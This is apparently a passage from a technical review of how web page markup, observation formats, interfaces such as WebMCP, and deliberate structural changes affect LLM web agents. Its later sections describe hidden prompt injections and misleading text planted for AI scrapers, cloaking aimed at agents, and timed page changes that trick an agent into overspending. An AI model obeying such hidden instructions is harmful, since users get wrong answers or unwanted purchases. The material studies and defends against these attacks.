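Results from newer agents partly support Yutori's view. When Wu and colleagues added visual disturbances to pages, completion rates fell relatively little for agents that worked from screenshots and clicked by coordinates. They fell more for several agents that selected elements from a list, including Browser Use. Self-Operating Computer, which gets only a screenshot, was the most successful web agent on both clean and disturbed pages. Across all types of disturbance, its completion rate fell from 85.6% to 71.4%. WebVoyager's agent, which gets a numbered screenshot and the text of the elements, fell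 from 31.3% to 17.9%.

Both of those agents ran on GPT-5.5, so the 54-point difference between them on clean pages comes from the software around the model. With differences that large, seven agents are far too few to isolate the effect of vision, and Wu and colleagues call the comparison exploratory. Many of their visual disturbances are overlays, which can clutter the DOM as well as the screenshot. Across all the disturbances, including deliberately misleading ones, the share of runs without an unsafe action also fell, from 98.6% to 78.6% for Anthropic's screenshot-based agent, the largest fall among the web agents.

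The evidence is too weak to say whether text or images are generally the safer input. Text was safer for small open models on a few well-built sites, mostly because the vision models couldn't handle very old designs. Images may well be safer for capable agents on a wide range of badly coded sites, but no controlled test has measured this. To settle the question, researchers would have to change the code and the appearance separately on the same sites, and run one strong model with each kind of input.

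### Phone layouts and the strongest models

No published study seems to have tested the strongest models of late 2026 on a complete redesign, browser zoom, or responsive layouts, which rearrange a page to fit the width of the window. When someone opens the lamp shop's page on a phone or makes the window smaller, the page might stack its three cards in one column and replace the menu with an icon. This combines several changes from the experiments above: elements move, some drop below the visible part of the page, and one control may need an extra click.

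Responsive layouts could affect text agents too. If a site switches to its phone menu, an agent that learned to navigate the site in a wide window may look for a link that isn't in the accessibility tree until the agent opens the menu.

Research on real variation between users has only just begun. *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (October 2026), a study of phone agents, points out that earlier robustness tests mostly use artificial or temporary changes. It examines how the same task differs between people whose apps contain different personal records. Similarly, if a shop arranges its home page differently for each customer, an agent might work for one customer and fail for the next, even without a redesign.

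Zooming the page probably reduces click accuracy less for stronger models than it did for the 7-billion-parameter ones. But Claude Sonnet 4.6, tested earlier in 2026 on desktop and web tasks, became less consistent after cosmetic changes, so it isn't safe to assume that any particular agent will be unaffected. Before launching a redesign, a site owner can test an agent by giving it the same tasks on the old and new versions, at two or three window widths, with several runs of each.

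## Does the format in which the page is given to the model change the result?

An agent's software changes the structure of every page the agent visits, even if the website never changes. Before the model receives the lamp page, the software may cut it off at a length limit, delete elements that seem irrelevant, convert the HTML to Markdown (plain text with simple marks for headings and lists), or replace it with the accessibility tree.

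| Step | What the model still gets | What it may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the page after a fixed number of tokens | The first lamps in the list | The clip lamp |
| Keep only the elements most relevant to the instruction | "Floor lamp" and some of the buttons | Prices, and which button belongs to which lamp |
| Convert to Markdown | Names as headings, prices as text | The buttons |
| Switch to the accessibility tree | Names, prices, buttons and their roles | Class names such as `price`, and the layout rules |
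| Remove containers that have no role | The same lines in the same order | The grouping of each card, if the cards are `<div>` elements |

Truncation is dangerous because the shortened page can look complete. If the limit falls just after the floor lamp's card, the model gets a list of two lamps and will probably say that the cheapest costs $30. A change unrelated to the lamps, such as a longer menu at the top or a few extra wrappers around that menu, can push the clip lamp past the limit.

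*Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier agents that score each element by its relevance to the instruction and pass only the highest-scoring ones to the model. For "put the floor lamp in my cart", the heading "Floor lamp" should score well. But the three buttons have the same text, so a program that scores each element on its own can't tell them apart. If it keeps the heading and one button, the button may belong to another lamp.

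Markdown works better for answering questions about a page than for acting on it. A model can still read that a clip lamp costs $18, but ordinary Markdown has no notation for buttons, so the model has no button to click.

Even the accessibility tree comes in several versions. BrowserGym, a widely used framework for testing web agents, removes every container that has no role or properties, and *Region4Web* points out that this can flatten groups of related elements into one list. The cards on the lamp page are `<li>` elements, which have a role, so BrowserGym keeps them. If the shop had built them from `<div>` elements, only the order of the lines would connect each button to its lamp.

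### HTML or the accessibility tree?

In April 2026, Enomoto and colleagues tested whether reducing pages still helps now that models can take long inputs. They used WorkArena L1, a benchmark of office tasks on the business platform ServiceNow, such as filtering a list or ordering a laptop. It has 330 tasks, with ten variants of each of 33 kinds.

The agent received either the accessibility tree or HTML that included layout information from the CSS. For GPT-5.1, the tree averaged 6,720 tokens per step and the HTML 56,653. In both cases, the model selected elements by their ids. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

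| Model | Reasoning | Accessibility tree | HTML | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | not varied | 52.4 | 67.0 | +14.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | high | 55.8 | 73.3 | +17.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | low | 49.1 | 57.9 | +8.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | up to 16,384 tokens | 45.5 | 56.7 | +11.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | up to 128 tokens | 28.5 | 34.5 | +6.0 |
| o3-mini | high | 39.7 | 32.1 | −7.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | high | 46.7 | 38.8 | −7.9 |
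| gpt-oss-120b | low | 33.6 | 24.8 | −8.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | high | 46.4 | 27.6 | −18.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | low | 20.0 | 18.2 | −1.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | not varied | 45.0 | 39.8 | −5.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B Thinking | not varied | 33.2 | 26.1 | −7.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B Instruct | none | 22.7 | 25.5 | +2.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | none | 18.2 | 3.6 | −14.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | none | 0.0 | 1.2 | +1.2 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all did better with HTML, while o3-mini and most of the open models did worse. The two small gains among the open models were nine and four tasks, so they could be due to chance.

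More reasoning doubled GPT-5.1's gain from HTML and nearly doubled Gemini's, measured in points. In relative terms, Gemini's gain hardly changed, since HTML raised its success rate by 21% with the small reasoning budget and by 25% with the large one. For gpt-oss-20b, more reasoning made HTML's disadvantage much larger, adding 26 points to the model's score with the accessibility tree but only 9 with HTML. Extra reasoning seems to help most with a format the model can already handle.

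The gains came mainly from a few kinds of task. Filtering lists contributed 11.8 of Claude's 14.6 points. Since only 60 of the 330 tasks involve filtering, Claude's success rate on those must have risen by about 65 points. GPT-5.1 at high effort gained on filtering, sorting and reading charts, but lost 1.8 points on filling in forms. Ordering from a catalogue accounted for 11.2 of the 18.8 points that gpt-oss-20b lost. ServiceNow's accessibility tree may lack something needed to operate its list controls. If so, HTML would help less on a site with a better tree.

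Enomoto and colleagues also counted the actions that the browser rejected. With HTML, gpt-oss-20b named nonexistent elements much more often, while GPT-5.1 did so only slightly more often. All the models they examined tried less often to click an element covered by another when they were given HTML. The HTML included `z-index`, a CSS value that determines which of two overlapping elements is on top. Vardanyan had found that accessibility trees lack this information. Enomoto and colleagues suspect that the stronger models used it, but didn't test this by deleting the value.

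### Tags or indentation?

In the main comparison, the HTML had more information than the accessibility tree, but it also used tags where the tree used indentation. To separate the two differences, Enomoto and colleagues wrote both kinds of content in both ways. For the floor lamp's card, the tree would look roughly like this:

```
Indented                        Tagged
[6] listitem                    <listitem id="6">
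  [7] heading 'Floor lamp'        <heading id="7">Floor lamp</heading>
  [8] text '$55'                  <text id="8">$55</text>
  [9] button 'Add to cart'        <button id="9">Add to cart</button>
                                </listitem>
```

Whether models did better with the tree or with HTML depended on the model. When both formats used tags, GPT-5.1 completed 60.0% of tasks from the tree and 73.3% from HTML. When both used indentation, Gemini completed 45.5% from the tree and 48.2% from HTML. Using HTML instead of the tree lowered gpt-oss-20b's score by 20.6 points when both were tagged and by about 31.5 points when both were indented. It lowered gpt-oss-120b's score by 11.2 and 20.0 points, respectively.

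Enomoto and colleagues conclude that stronger models benefit from HTML in either format. This is convincing for GPT-5.1, which kept 13.3 points of its 17.5-point gain. Gemini's gain shrank from 11.2 points to 2.7 (about nine tasks), so much of its original gain may have come from the tags.

The control also shows that syntax alone affects the result. When indentation replaced the HTML tags and the content stayed the same, success fell from 56.7% to 48.2% for Gemini, from 38.8% to 26.7% for gpt-oss-120b, and from 27.6% to 14.8% for gpt-oss-20b. The accessibility tree also worked better with tags, by 2 to 4 points, for the GPT-5.1 and gpt-oss models. Models have probably seen far more tagged pages than indented ones in training. A closing tag also shows where a card ends, which is harder to tell from indentation in a long list.

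HTML used more than eight times as many tokens as the tree, so smaller additions to the tree are worth considering. Adding a screenshot took about 700 tokens and raised GPT-5.1's success rate by 6.7 points at low effort, which was most of the gain from HTML. The screenshot added only 3.9 points at high effort, and only 1.2 for Claude.

Giving the agent its earlier observations also helped. With the trees from the last nine steps, GPT-5.1's score at high effort rose from 55.8% to 58.8%. It did equally well when given only the changes at each step, which took about a third of the tokens. Agents with a history tended to repeat their last action less often.

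### Shrinking the HTML

D2Snap, the program that Schiepanski and Piël used to remove nested elements, can also remove attributes and text. Its settings for elements ($r_e$), attributes ($r_a$) and text ($r_t$) each take a value between 0 and 1, and higher values remove more.

The element setting thins out the nesting. If the tree has height $h$, the program aims for a height of

$$\max\big(1,\ \lceil h\,(1-r_e)\rceil\big).$$

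It spreads the removals evenly over the levels. An element at depth $d > 1$ gives way to its own children if

$$\lfloor d\, r_e \rfloor > \lfloor (d-1)\, r_e \rfloor,$$

so $r_e = 0.5$ removes every second level. The program never removes buttons, links or other controls, and it turns headings and similar elements into Markdown.

GPT-4o scored each attribute name by its importance and frequency, giving 0.91 to `href`, 0.77 to `class` and 0.32 to `role`. The program deletes every attribute whose score is below the threshold $r_a$. For text, it ranks the sentences in each passage by how central they are and drops the lowest. It always keeps at least one sentence per passage, so names and prices remain.

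With $r_e = 0.9$ and a low $r_a$, the lamp page would look roughly like this:

```html
<ul class="products">
### Desk lamp
$30
<button>Add to cart</button>
### Floor lamp
$55
<button>Add to cart</button>
### Clip lamp
$18
<button>Add to cart</button>
</ul>
```

The cards are gone, but each heading still shows where a new lamp starts. If the shop had put the names in plain `<div>` elements, the model would have to rely on order alone.

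The 52 page snapshots in the test came from 18 tasks on real websites. A person solved each task, and two software engineers marked the elements in each snapshot that would advance the task. GPT-4o then had to name a correct set of elements.

| Input | Correct | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Set-of-marks screenshot with a text list of elements | 67% | 3,800 |
| The text list alone | 62% | 1,500 |
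| Plain screenshot | 2% | 2,300 |
| Full HTML | 42% | 139,800 |
| D2Snap, all settings at 0.3 | 71% | 26,100 |
| D2Snap, elements at 0.9, the rest at 0.3 | 73% | 21,500 |
| D2Snap, attributes at 0.9, the rest at 0.3 | 67% | 12,200 |
| D2Snap, text at 0.9, the rest at 0.3 | 71% | 25,600 |
| Markdown with the controls left as HTML | 46% | 5,200 |

Full HTML scored low mostly because about 42% of the full pages exceeded GPT-4o's limit of 128,000 tokens. If all of those counted as failures, the model was right on 22 of the 30 pages that fitted, or 73%, the same as with the best D2Snap settings. The pages that fitted were probably simpler, so the comparison isn't fair, but it suggests that D2Snap helped GPT-4o mainly by making pages fit, which matters less for models with higher limits.

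D2Snap scored 73% and set-of-marks 67%, a difference of three snapshots that could easily be chance. Schiepanski and Piël also chose their preferred settings from 15 combinations after seeing the results, which tends to inflate the chosen combination's score.

They conclude that attributes matter most. The table's direct comparison, 71% against 67%, covers only two snapshots, but the other combinations support the conclusion. The four with the attribute setting at 0.9 scored 56 to 67%, while the nine with lower settings scored 67 to 73%. Cutting the text or most of the nesting made no visible difference.

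The test may exaggerate the value of attributes, because GPT-4o had to identify each element by a CSS selector. Without ids and classes, it had to write something like "the second button in the list". An agent that refers to elements by number wouldn't have this problem.

### Grouping elements into regions

*Region4Web* divides the accessibility tree into regions that each serve a purpose, such as a menu or a product card. A small neural network works from the bottom of the tree to the top and decides whether to keep or cut each link between a parent and a child. The pieces that remain are the regions. A language model with 0.6 billion parameters then labels each region with its purpose ("product card") and summarizes its state, such as the product's name, price and available actions.

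When the agent opens a page, its main model uses these descriptions to choose the regions it needs. It then receives the full content of those regions, but only the purpose of each of the others. To put the floor lamp in the cart, the model could choose just that lamp's card, which would keep the name, price and button together. To find the cheapest lamp, it would need all three cards, because the description "product card" doesn't include a price. The agent can also ask for the whole page. With GPT-5.1, it did so in 38% of tasks.

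On WebArena's 812 tasks, the system shortened the observations of four models by 30 to 54% and raised their success rates by 1.7 to 3.0 percentage points. For GPT-5.1, the average observation fell from 6,116 tokens to 4,302, and success rose from 45.2% to 47.5%. The effect varied by site. Qwen3.5-27B's success rate rose from 22.9% to 38.6% in the shop but fell from 53.8% to 46.2% in the shop's administration pages. In two existing agents running on GPT-4o, overall success changed by less than a percentage point. The evidence is therefore stronger for the reduction in tokens than for the gain in success.

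Selecting regions rather than individual elements seems to help. On a smaller set of 165 tasks, GPT-5.1 completed 53.9% with the full system, which selects regions, and 46.1% with a version that selected individual elements, a difference of about 13 tasks. With the ordinary tree, it completed 48.5%.

The method needs well-formed accessibility trees, and its training data suggest that these are rare. GPT-5 mini divided 21,974 pages from 253 real websites into regions and then checked the results. Only 2,052 pages (9%) passed, since a single bad region excluded the whole page. *Region4Web* attributes most of the exclusions to noise on real sites. The network therefore learned from unusually tidy pages, and even on held-out pages from this set, only about 77% of its regions matched the reference ones. On a shop page full of unlabelled `<div>` elements, the system might put the floor lamp's name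 and button in different regions and then hide one of them.

### Can an agent avoid the page altogether?

A website can also offer its data and functions directly to agents. Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025), in *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, compared four ways of using the same four simulated shops, which listed 4,421 product offers:

- **HTML browsing:** the agent clicks links and fills in forms. Despite the name, it reads the accessibility tree.
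- **Retrieval (RAG):** the agent searches an index of text that a program has already collected from the shops' pages.
- **MCP (Model Context Protocol):** the agent calls functions that each shop provides, such as a product search, with names and result formats that differ between shops.
- **NLWeb:** the agent asks each shop a question in ordinary language and gets records back in a shared vocabulary.

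The agents attempted 91 tasks, from finding a particular processor to completing a checkout. The table shows averages over GPT-4.1, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4. A search counts as completed only if the agent returns exactly the right set of products. F1, which combines precision and recall, gives partial credit.

| Interface | Completed | F1 | Tokens per task | Cost per task | Time per task |
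|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML browsing | 57% | 0.67 | 241,136 | $0.52 | 291 s |
| Retrieval | 68% | 0.77 | 46,667 | $0.10 | 50 s |
| MCP | 62% | 0.75 | 139,569 | $0.27 | 62 s |
| NLWeb | 64% | 0.76 | 71,214 | $0.10 | 53 s |

Retrieval, MCP and NLWeb save a lot of time and money compared with browsing, but whether they succeed more often depends on the model and the task. With GPT-5, completion rates weighted by the size of each task group are about 70% for browsing, 73% for MCP and NLWeb, and 79% for retrieval. On vague requests, such as one for a keyboard suited to remote work, browsing had a higher average F1 than retrieval or MCP. When browsing, GPT-4.1 completed every cart and checkout task, while GPT-5 completed only two thirds of them.

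The agents also differed in how they searched, not only in the page structure they were given. The browsing agent used the shops' ordinary search boxes, while the other three used a search that matches products by meaning. Better search boxes might have narrowed the gap.

Structure still matters with these interfaces. A retrieval index depends on a program that strips markup and menus from each page, and that program can go wrong when the markup changes. With MCP, function names and result formats differ between shops, just as their pages do. Results still arrive in some order, and Allouah and colleagues found position bias in a plain JSON list as well as on a page.

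Steiner and colleagues also found many errors that had little to do with the interface. About a quarter of the wrongly included products failed a stated requirement, such as memory size. Agents sometimes read "more than" as "equal to".

Through an interface, an agent can do only what somebody has built into it. If the lamp shop's page offers gift wrapping but its MCP functions don't, the agent has to go to the page to order it. An index may still list a lamp that sold out an hour ago. It also can't process orders, so the researchers had to write separate purchase functions for the retrieval agent. MCP and NLWeb need work from every site owner, whereas browsing works on sites that haven't been adapted for agents.

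### WebMCP

WebMCP is a proposal for letting a web page offer tools to an agent in the browser. The site's developer registers a JavaScript function as a tool, or adds attributes to an HTML form so that the browser treats the form as one. On the lamp page, the agent could call `add_to_cart("floor lamp")` without looking for a button. Renaming classes, adding wrappers or reordering the cards wouldn't affect the call, as long as the shop's function still worked. A tool made from a form depends more on the markup, because the form's fields become the tool's inputs.

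Microsoft's *Expose site actions to AI agents with WebMCP* (2026) says that layout changes can make an agent's ordinary clicks less reliable, and gives this as a reason to use WebMCP. No published test seems to have measured how much WebMCP reduces failures after such a change.

As of December 2026, WebMCP is still experimental. Its specification, the Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP*, is a draft and is not on the W3C standards track. Google Chrome (2026) offers a public trial starting with version 149. According to *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents* (Nabors, 2026), the trial runs through version 156, and ChatGPT's built-in browser also supports WebMCP. Developers can also test it in Microsoft Edge from version 159. In August, *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites* (Southern, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Shopify and Cloudflare were putting WebMCP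 into live products. But the draft keeps changing, and Nabors lists several functions that its editors removed or replaced during the year.

Apple's Safari team formally opposed the proposal in June (Grigsby, 2026, *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users*). The team argues that if agents find a site hard to use, its HTML and ARIA need fixing, which would also help people who use screen readers. It adds that an agent still has to choose a tool by its description, which may not match what the tool does (quoted in hidde.blog's *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics*). Mozilla is watching without taking a side, according to W3C TAG's *Incubation*, the minutes of a review by W3C's architecture group. Farolino (2026), who edits the draft for Google, wrote in August that reviewers kept asking why agents needed a separate layer instead of richer HTML.

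WebMCP also has practical limits. Google notes that an agent has to open a site to find out whether it has any tools, and that complex sites will probably need new code. Tools belong to a single document, so every new page has to register its own. Microsoft advises developers to keep the normal controls, because the site has to work without WebMCP. An agent will also need those controls for anything the site hasn't registered as a tool.

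## Can structure be changed on purpose to block or mislead a model?

People see a page after the browser has applied its styles and run its scripts. Most automated readers instead get the output of a parser, a program that looks for standard tags such as `<img>` and `<a>` and discards much of the rest. A site owner can therefore write markup that displays normally but contains very little that a parser looks for.

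Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *WebCloak*, used this gap to defend pages against scraping. They saved 237 pages from 50 busy websites, marked 10,895 images on them as worth copying, and asked scrapers driven by language models to return the images' addresses. The pages averaged about 332,000 tokens, too many for GPT-4o or Claude 3.5, so the scrapers had to shrink each page first or have a model write a script that searched it for image tags.

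In a first trial on five pages, 27 of 32 scraper variants extracted several correct images. Five novices using such tools took 1.5 to 4 minutes per website, while five experts who wrote their own code took about 31 minutes. Agents that worked only from screenshots usually got lost after a few steps. For the main tests, Li and colleagues kept three strong scrapers: scripts written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the crawler Crawl4AI, and Browser Use.

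### Random markup and hidden text

WebCloak's structural layer replaces image tags with meaningless ones, which it chooses at random for each visit. On the lamp page, the floor lamp's picture might change like this:

```html
<!-- before -->
<img src="floor-lamp.jpg" alt="Floor lamp">

<!-- after -->
<div qzkv="x8!f2m..." src="decoy.jpg"></div>
```

The random attribute contains the picture's scrambled address, and the ordinary-looking `src` is a decoy. After the page loads, a script unscrambles the address and displays the picture as the background of the `<div>`, so a visitor sees the same lamp as before.

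A second layer adds misleading text around each image, such as a claim that the image is only a placeholder or that the site forbids copying it. Some of this text goes into the image's `alt` description, and the rest goes into extra elements that a style rule hides. One language model writes the text, and another tries to extract the images. The first model then builds on the versions that worked best.

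With both layers of WebCloak, all three scrapers found 0% of the marked images, a share known as recall. The best-known figure, a fall in recall from 88.7% to 0%, comes from 27 pages that Li and colleagues picked because scrapers did especially well on them. Across all 237 pages, the scrapers found 54 to 63% of the images without the defence. The table shows recall on the 27 pages with WebCloak and with simpler defences.

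| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro scripts | Crawl4AI | Browser Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.1% | 95.3% | 77.7% |
| Scramble the whole source file | 0.0% | 95.3% | 74.6% |
| Load the images later, with a script | 0.0% | 89.8% | 74.3% |
| Give every image the same unfamiliar tag | 9.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Add simple hidden warnings | 81.8% | 80.5% | 57.8% |
| WebCloak | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Scrambling the source file stopped the scripts but hardly affected Crawl4AI and Browser Use, because they read the DOM after the browser had undone the scrambling. Changing the image tags in the DOM was far more effective.

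The structural layer seems to be enough on its own. When Li and colleagues tested it without the hidden text, recall was 0% for all three scrapers, so adding the text could not have lowered it further. The hidden text also reduces recall by itself. On pages with only the text layer, recall was still about 31% for Crawl4AI and 21% for Browser Use with 90% of the hidden text deleted, and it rose to 97% and 85% only when all of it was removed.

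Random names matter once a scraper adapts. A model that examined the page and rewrote its script reached 52.3% recall with the fixed unfamiliar tag, but only 0.13% with random names. Li and colleagues also gave scrapers examples of the scrambled tags and hidden text from the full defence, and told them to ignore the hidden text. The best result was 1.58%, from Crawl4AI. Two or three more rounds of correction raised the scripts' recall only from 0.20% to 0.30%.

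These results apply to fairly unskilled attackers. Li and colleagues assume that nobody will repair the code by hand for each page or rebuild a scraper's parser, and they accept that an expert could work out how a single page restores its images. The published prompts for the adapting scrapers also leave out the restoring script, which is probably the most useful clue. A late-2026 coding agent that could study this script might do much better than the 2025 models in the test. The conference's reviewers doubted that WebCloak was much better than standard defences. The results with the fixed tag give some support to this doubt, but only for scrapers that don't adapt.

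The task also helps explain the perfect score. In *StressWeb*, noisy markup lowered agents' scores by only about 4 points, but those agents had screenshots and mostly needed to find things that were visible. An image's address isn't shown on the screen, so a scraper that has to return it depends on the markup. WebCloak makes the original file hard to find, but the picture is still in any screenshot of the page.

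The structural layer takes 13 milliseconds per page on the server and about 52 in the browser, while the hidden text takes around three minutes per page to prepare. Li and colleagues describe the extra loading time as negligible and say that the largest element on the page appeared 0.88 seconds later in Chrome on a Mac. However, their table lists that delay as 4.52 seconds and gives 0.88 seconds as the delay for the first visible content. On Windows, both delays were about a second or less.

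### Hiding text from a parser

Pictures are easier to disguise than words, because a browser can paint a picture from a script but normally needs the words themselves in the DOM. Brach, Petrik and colleagues (2025), in *Ghosts in the Markup*, compared several ways of protecting text. Their most effective structural method puts every character in its own element and adds a hidden random character after it. The floor lamp's price might become:

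```html
<span>$</span><span class="obf">k</span>
<span>5</span><span class="obf">2</span>
<span>5</span><span class="obf">q</span>
```

A style rule hides everything with the class `obf`. Visitors see "$55", but a parser that ignores the rule gets "$k525q".

The other methods added hidden content and left the real text unchanged. "Overload" scattered large amounts of random text through the page, "misdirection" put the content of a different page at the top, and "injection" added an instruction for the model to translate its answer into French. Brach and colleagues tested these on 15 recipes, 100 invented personal profiles and SWDE, a standard collection of pages for data extraction. The table shows how often the extracted values exactly matched the correct ones, averaged over phi4, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o mini.

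| Method | SWDE | Profiles | Recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 21.8% | 76.9% | 89.4% |
| Overload | 14.2% | 13.9% | 26.1% |
| Misdirection | 19.4% | 66.0% | 25.2% |
| Injection | 21.8% | 76.3% | 70.7% |
| Split characters | 10.1% | 16.8% | 0.4% |
| Split characters and injection | 9.7% | 17.2% | 0.6% |

Brach and colleagues recommend combining split characters with injection, and report that the combination protects 37% better than either method alone. Their table doesn't support this, because the combination is within a point of split characters alone on every dataset. As with WebCloak, most of the protection came from the change to the markup.

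The models received HTML in these tests. When a program converted the pages to Markdown first, injection became much more effective on recipes, cutting exact matches from 85.8% to 22.9%. Markdown drops the class names and styles, so the model may have had no sign that the instruction was hidden. Split characters became less effective on profiles, with 29.8% of values still correct.

The method also makes pages much larger. With the combined defence, the average recipe page grew from 4 to 94 kilobytes. Across the three datasets, the mean increase was 1,773%, although the paper's limitations section reports 12 to 18%. The test pages were very small, so the percentage would be lower on a large commercial page. A more basic weakness is that a scraper can extract only the visible text from the browser, which leaves out the random characters.

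Some newer defences rely less on hiding things in the markup. *Out of Sight* (2026) changes the protected text itself in ways people barely notice, so that an agent's summary of it loses information. *WebMaze* (Zeng, Luo and Li, 2026) uses traps added to real pages to lead automated security scanners into a set of decoy pages. In tests with three scanners on 12 web applications, decoys made up 93% of the distinct pages the scanners requested.

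### Screen readers and welcome agents

A shop that scrambled its buttons and labels to stop scrapers could also lose customers who shop through an agent, because some agents also need standard markup. When OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, it advised site owners to add ARIA, as Roselli reports. HTML5 Accessibility's *ChatGPT sez Build with semantics first* quotes OpenAI's explanation that Atlas used "the same labels and roles that support screen readers". OpenAI has since withdrawn the browser, according to its notice *ChatGPT Atlas retirement*, but other agents still read the accessibility tree.

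Neither *WebCloak* nor *Ghosts in the Markup* reports a test with a screen reader. In the WebCloak user study, 35 people compared protected and original pages, and about 90% or more disagreed with statements that the protected ones looked different, loaded more slowly or had faults. This is good evidence only for sighted visitors. *Ghosts in the Markup* reports that its method caused problems in 8.2% of the page templates tested, including problems with some accessibility features, but doesn't say how many would affect a blind visitor.

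WebCloak's changes will probably cause trouble for people who use screen readers. A `<div>` with a background picture has no image role, so a screen reader wouldn't normally announce the floor lamp's photograph. If an image keeps its tag, its `alt` text may be one of the misleading messages. WebCloak hides some of its other messages by moving them off the screen, but that text stays in the accessibility tree, so a blind customer could hear a false warning beside every lamp.

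The papers also don't test whether an agent working for a customer can still search, fill in a form or buy something. WebCloak's main version changes only images, so "Add to cart" buttons might still work. But a customer's agent may run in Browser Use, the same framework that Li and colleagues used as a scraper, and nothing in the markup can distinguish the two purposes.

### When agents get a different page

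A website can also send agents a different page instead of trying to fool their parser. Each request includes a User-Agent header, a line of text that names the program making the request. A server can use this name to refuse the request or change its response, and a person who reads only the agent's answer can't easily notice.

In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (November 2026), Chen, Chen and Karray measured how often this happens. They requested pages from 4,705 popular sites under 16 identities, including ordinary Chrome. In the main test, they kept the address and software the same and, with one exception, changed only the declared name. Because pages also change by themselves, the researchers requested each one as Chrome three times and counted a difference only if it exceeded the normal variation. Without this control, comparing two Chrome requests flagged 7.2% of sites.

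| Declared name | Sites that refused | Sites that altered the page |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome, repeated | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Firefox | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Unknown research bot | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Claude-User | 17.7% | 3.2% |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2% | 4.6% |
| GPTBot (collects training data) | 26.2% | 4.3% |

Refusal was therefore much more common than alteration. Cloudflare and Akamai, two companies that deliver and protect other firms' websites, serve 49% of the sites but accounted for 75% of the refusals. Site owners may not always know about these blocking rules, since 88% of the refusals of assistants such as ChatGPT-User came from sites whose robots.txt file, which gives public instructions to bots, didn't exclude them. In *Publishers and Developers*, OpenAI advises sites that want to appear in ChatGPT's summaries to check that they aren't blocking its search crawler.

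The refusal rates probably overstate how often the companies' own agents are refused, because the researchers only imitated those agents by using their names. When they had Anthropic's real fetcher request 180 pages that their imitation had been refused, it received 77% of them. They didn't test OpenAI's fetcher this way. An independent developer who honestly declares an agent but can't prove its identity may face refusal rates closer to those in the table.

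Most of the alterations were also not specific to AI. Sites altered pages for the unknown bot almost as often, and only four sites sent AI programs text addressed to AI that Chrome didn't receive. In the clearest case, a major news publisher sent AI programs a page with a bank's sponsored text. This changes the content, so it falls outside the definition of a structural perturbation. Closer to a structural change, up to 0.6% of sites sent AI programs a finished page but first sent Chrome a nearly empty file and a script to fill it.

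When the agent's copy of a page differs from Chrome's, users can get different answers. Chen and colleagues had six open models answer questions from both copies of the same page. When the agent was refused the page, the share of pages with materially different answers was 83 to 100 percentage points higher than when the models used two ordinary Chrome copies. For shortened pages, it was 61 to 78 points higher. Testers who compare layouts on live sites should therefore check that the agent received the page, because a refusal could look like a failure to understand the markup.

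The study could have missed small but important changes. If the lamp shop charged agents $65 for the floor lamp and everyone else $55, one changed number would probably not be enough to flag the page. Chen and colleagues also couldn't see changes that a site shows only to verified agents, except those shown to Anthropic's fetcher.

### Changes between the look and the click

A page can also change after an agent has seen it but before the agent clicks. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) measured an average of 6.5 seconds between screenshot and click with Claude Opus 4.6, and found that comparing screenshots before the click missed nearly all changes made only in the DOM. The late banner on Chen and Wang's form was an accident, but an attacker can time such a change deliberately.

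Jiang and colleagues tested ten agents on 14 cases covering three kinds of change. Nine cases used pages the researchers built, and five used real websites such as eBay and Yahoo Finance.

| What changes while the model is working | Example | Agents affected |
|---|---|---|
| The layout | An advertisement takes a button's place | 7 of 10 |
| The data | A price rises above the user's limit | 10 of 10 |
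| The time allowed | A login code expires | 10 of 10 |

The three agents that withstood layout changes acted on DOM elements instead of coordinates, but this doesn't help if the data changes. Suppose a user asks a model to buy the floor lamp only if it costs less than $60. The model sees $55 and decides to buy, but the price rises to $65 before the click. The button is still the right element, so the click works and the user pays more than their limit.

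As a defence, Jiang and colleagues added a monitor that runs in the browser while the model chooses an action. One part records added or removed nodes, changed text, and changes to attributes that affect how an element works. The other records changes in the size of visible elements. Just before the action, the monitor checks both records. If either contains a change, it cancels the action and alerts the user.

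The test of the monitor used one agent, OpenAI's sample application, with ten runs of each case. Every case produced at least one wrong or outdated action without the monitor, and none did with it. Adding a warning about page changes to the model's instructions made no difference, which is unsurprising because the model can't see a change that happens after its last observation.

The monitor adds less than 0.05 seconds per step. A gap of about 0.13 seconds remains between the check and the action, compared with 10 to 15 seconds of planning. If planning takes between $a$ and $b$ seconds, with every duration equally likely, and the remaining gap lasts $w$ seconds, a single change on the page falls into the gap with a probability of at most

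$$\frac{w}{b-a} = \frac{0.13}{15-10} = 2.6\%.$$

In practice it happened less often. In trials by Jiang and colleagues, the agent acted wrongly in 2 of 1,000 when the change came at a fixed time and in 3 of 1,000 when it came at a random time.

However, the monitor could also keep an agent from completing its task. It reacts to any relevant change anywhere on the page, so a rotating advertisement could stop the agent from clicking a button that hasn't moved. Jiang and colleagues mention such false alarms but don't report how often they occur. The monitor may also miss some movements, such as an animation that slides a button sideways without changing the DOM or the button's size, because browsers' size observers don't report changes of position.

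After a change, the agent could call the model again instead of stopping. Chen and Wang found that this works if the page then stays still. When a target jumped once, a second call to Qwen3.8-27B led to a correct click in 99 of 100 trials. When the target drifted at 2 pixels per second, the original click would have hit it every time, but the second call took so long that every new click missed. Updating only the position, as in the banner test, took about a thousandth of a second and again succeeded in all 100 trials.

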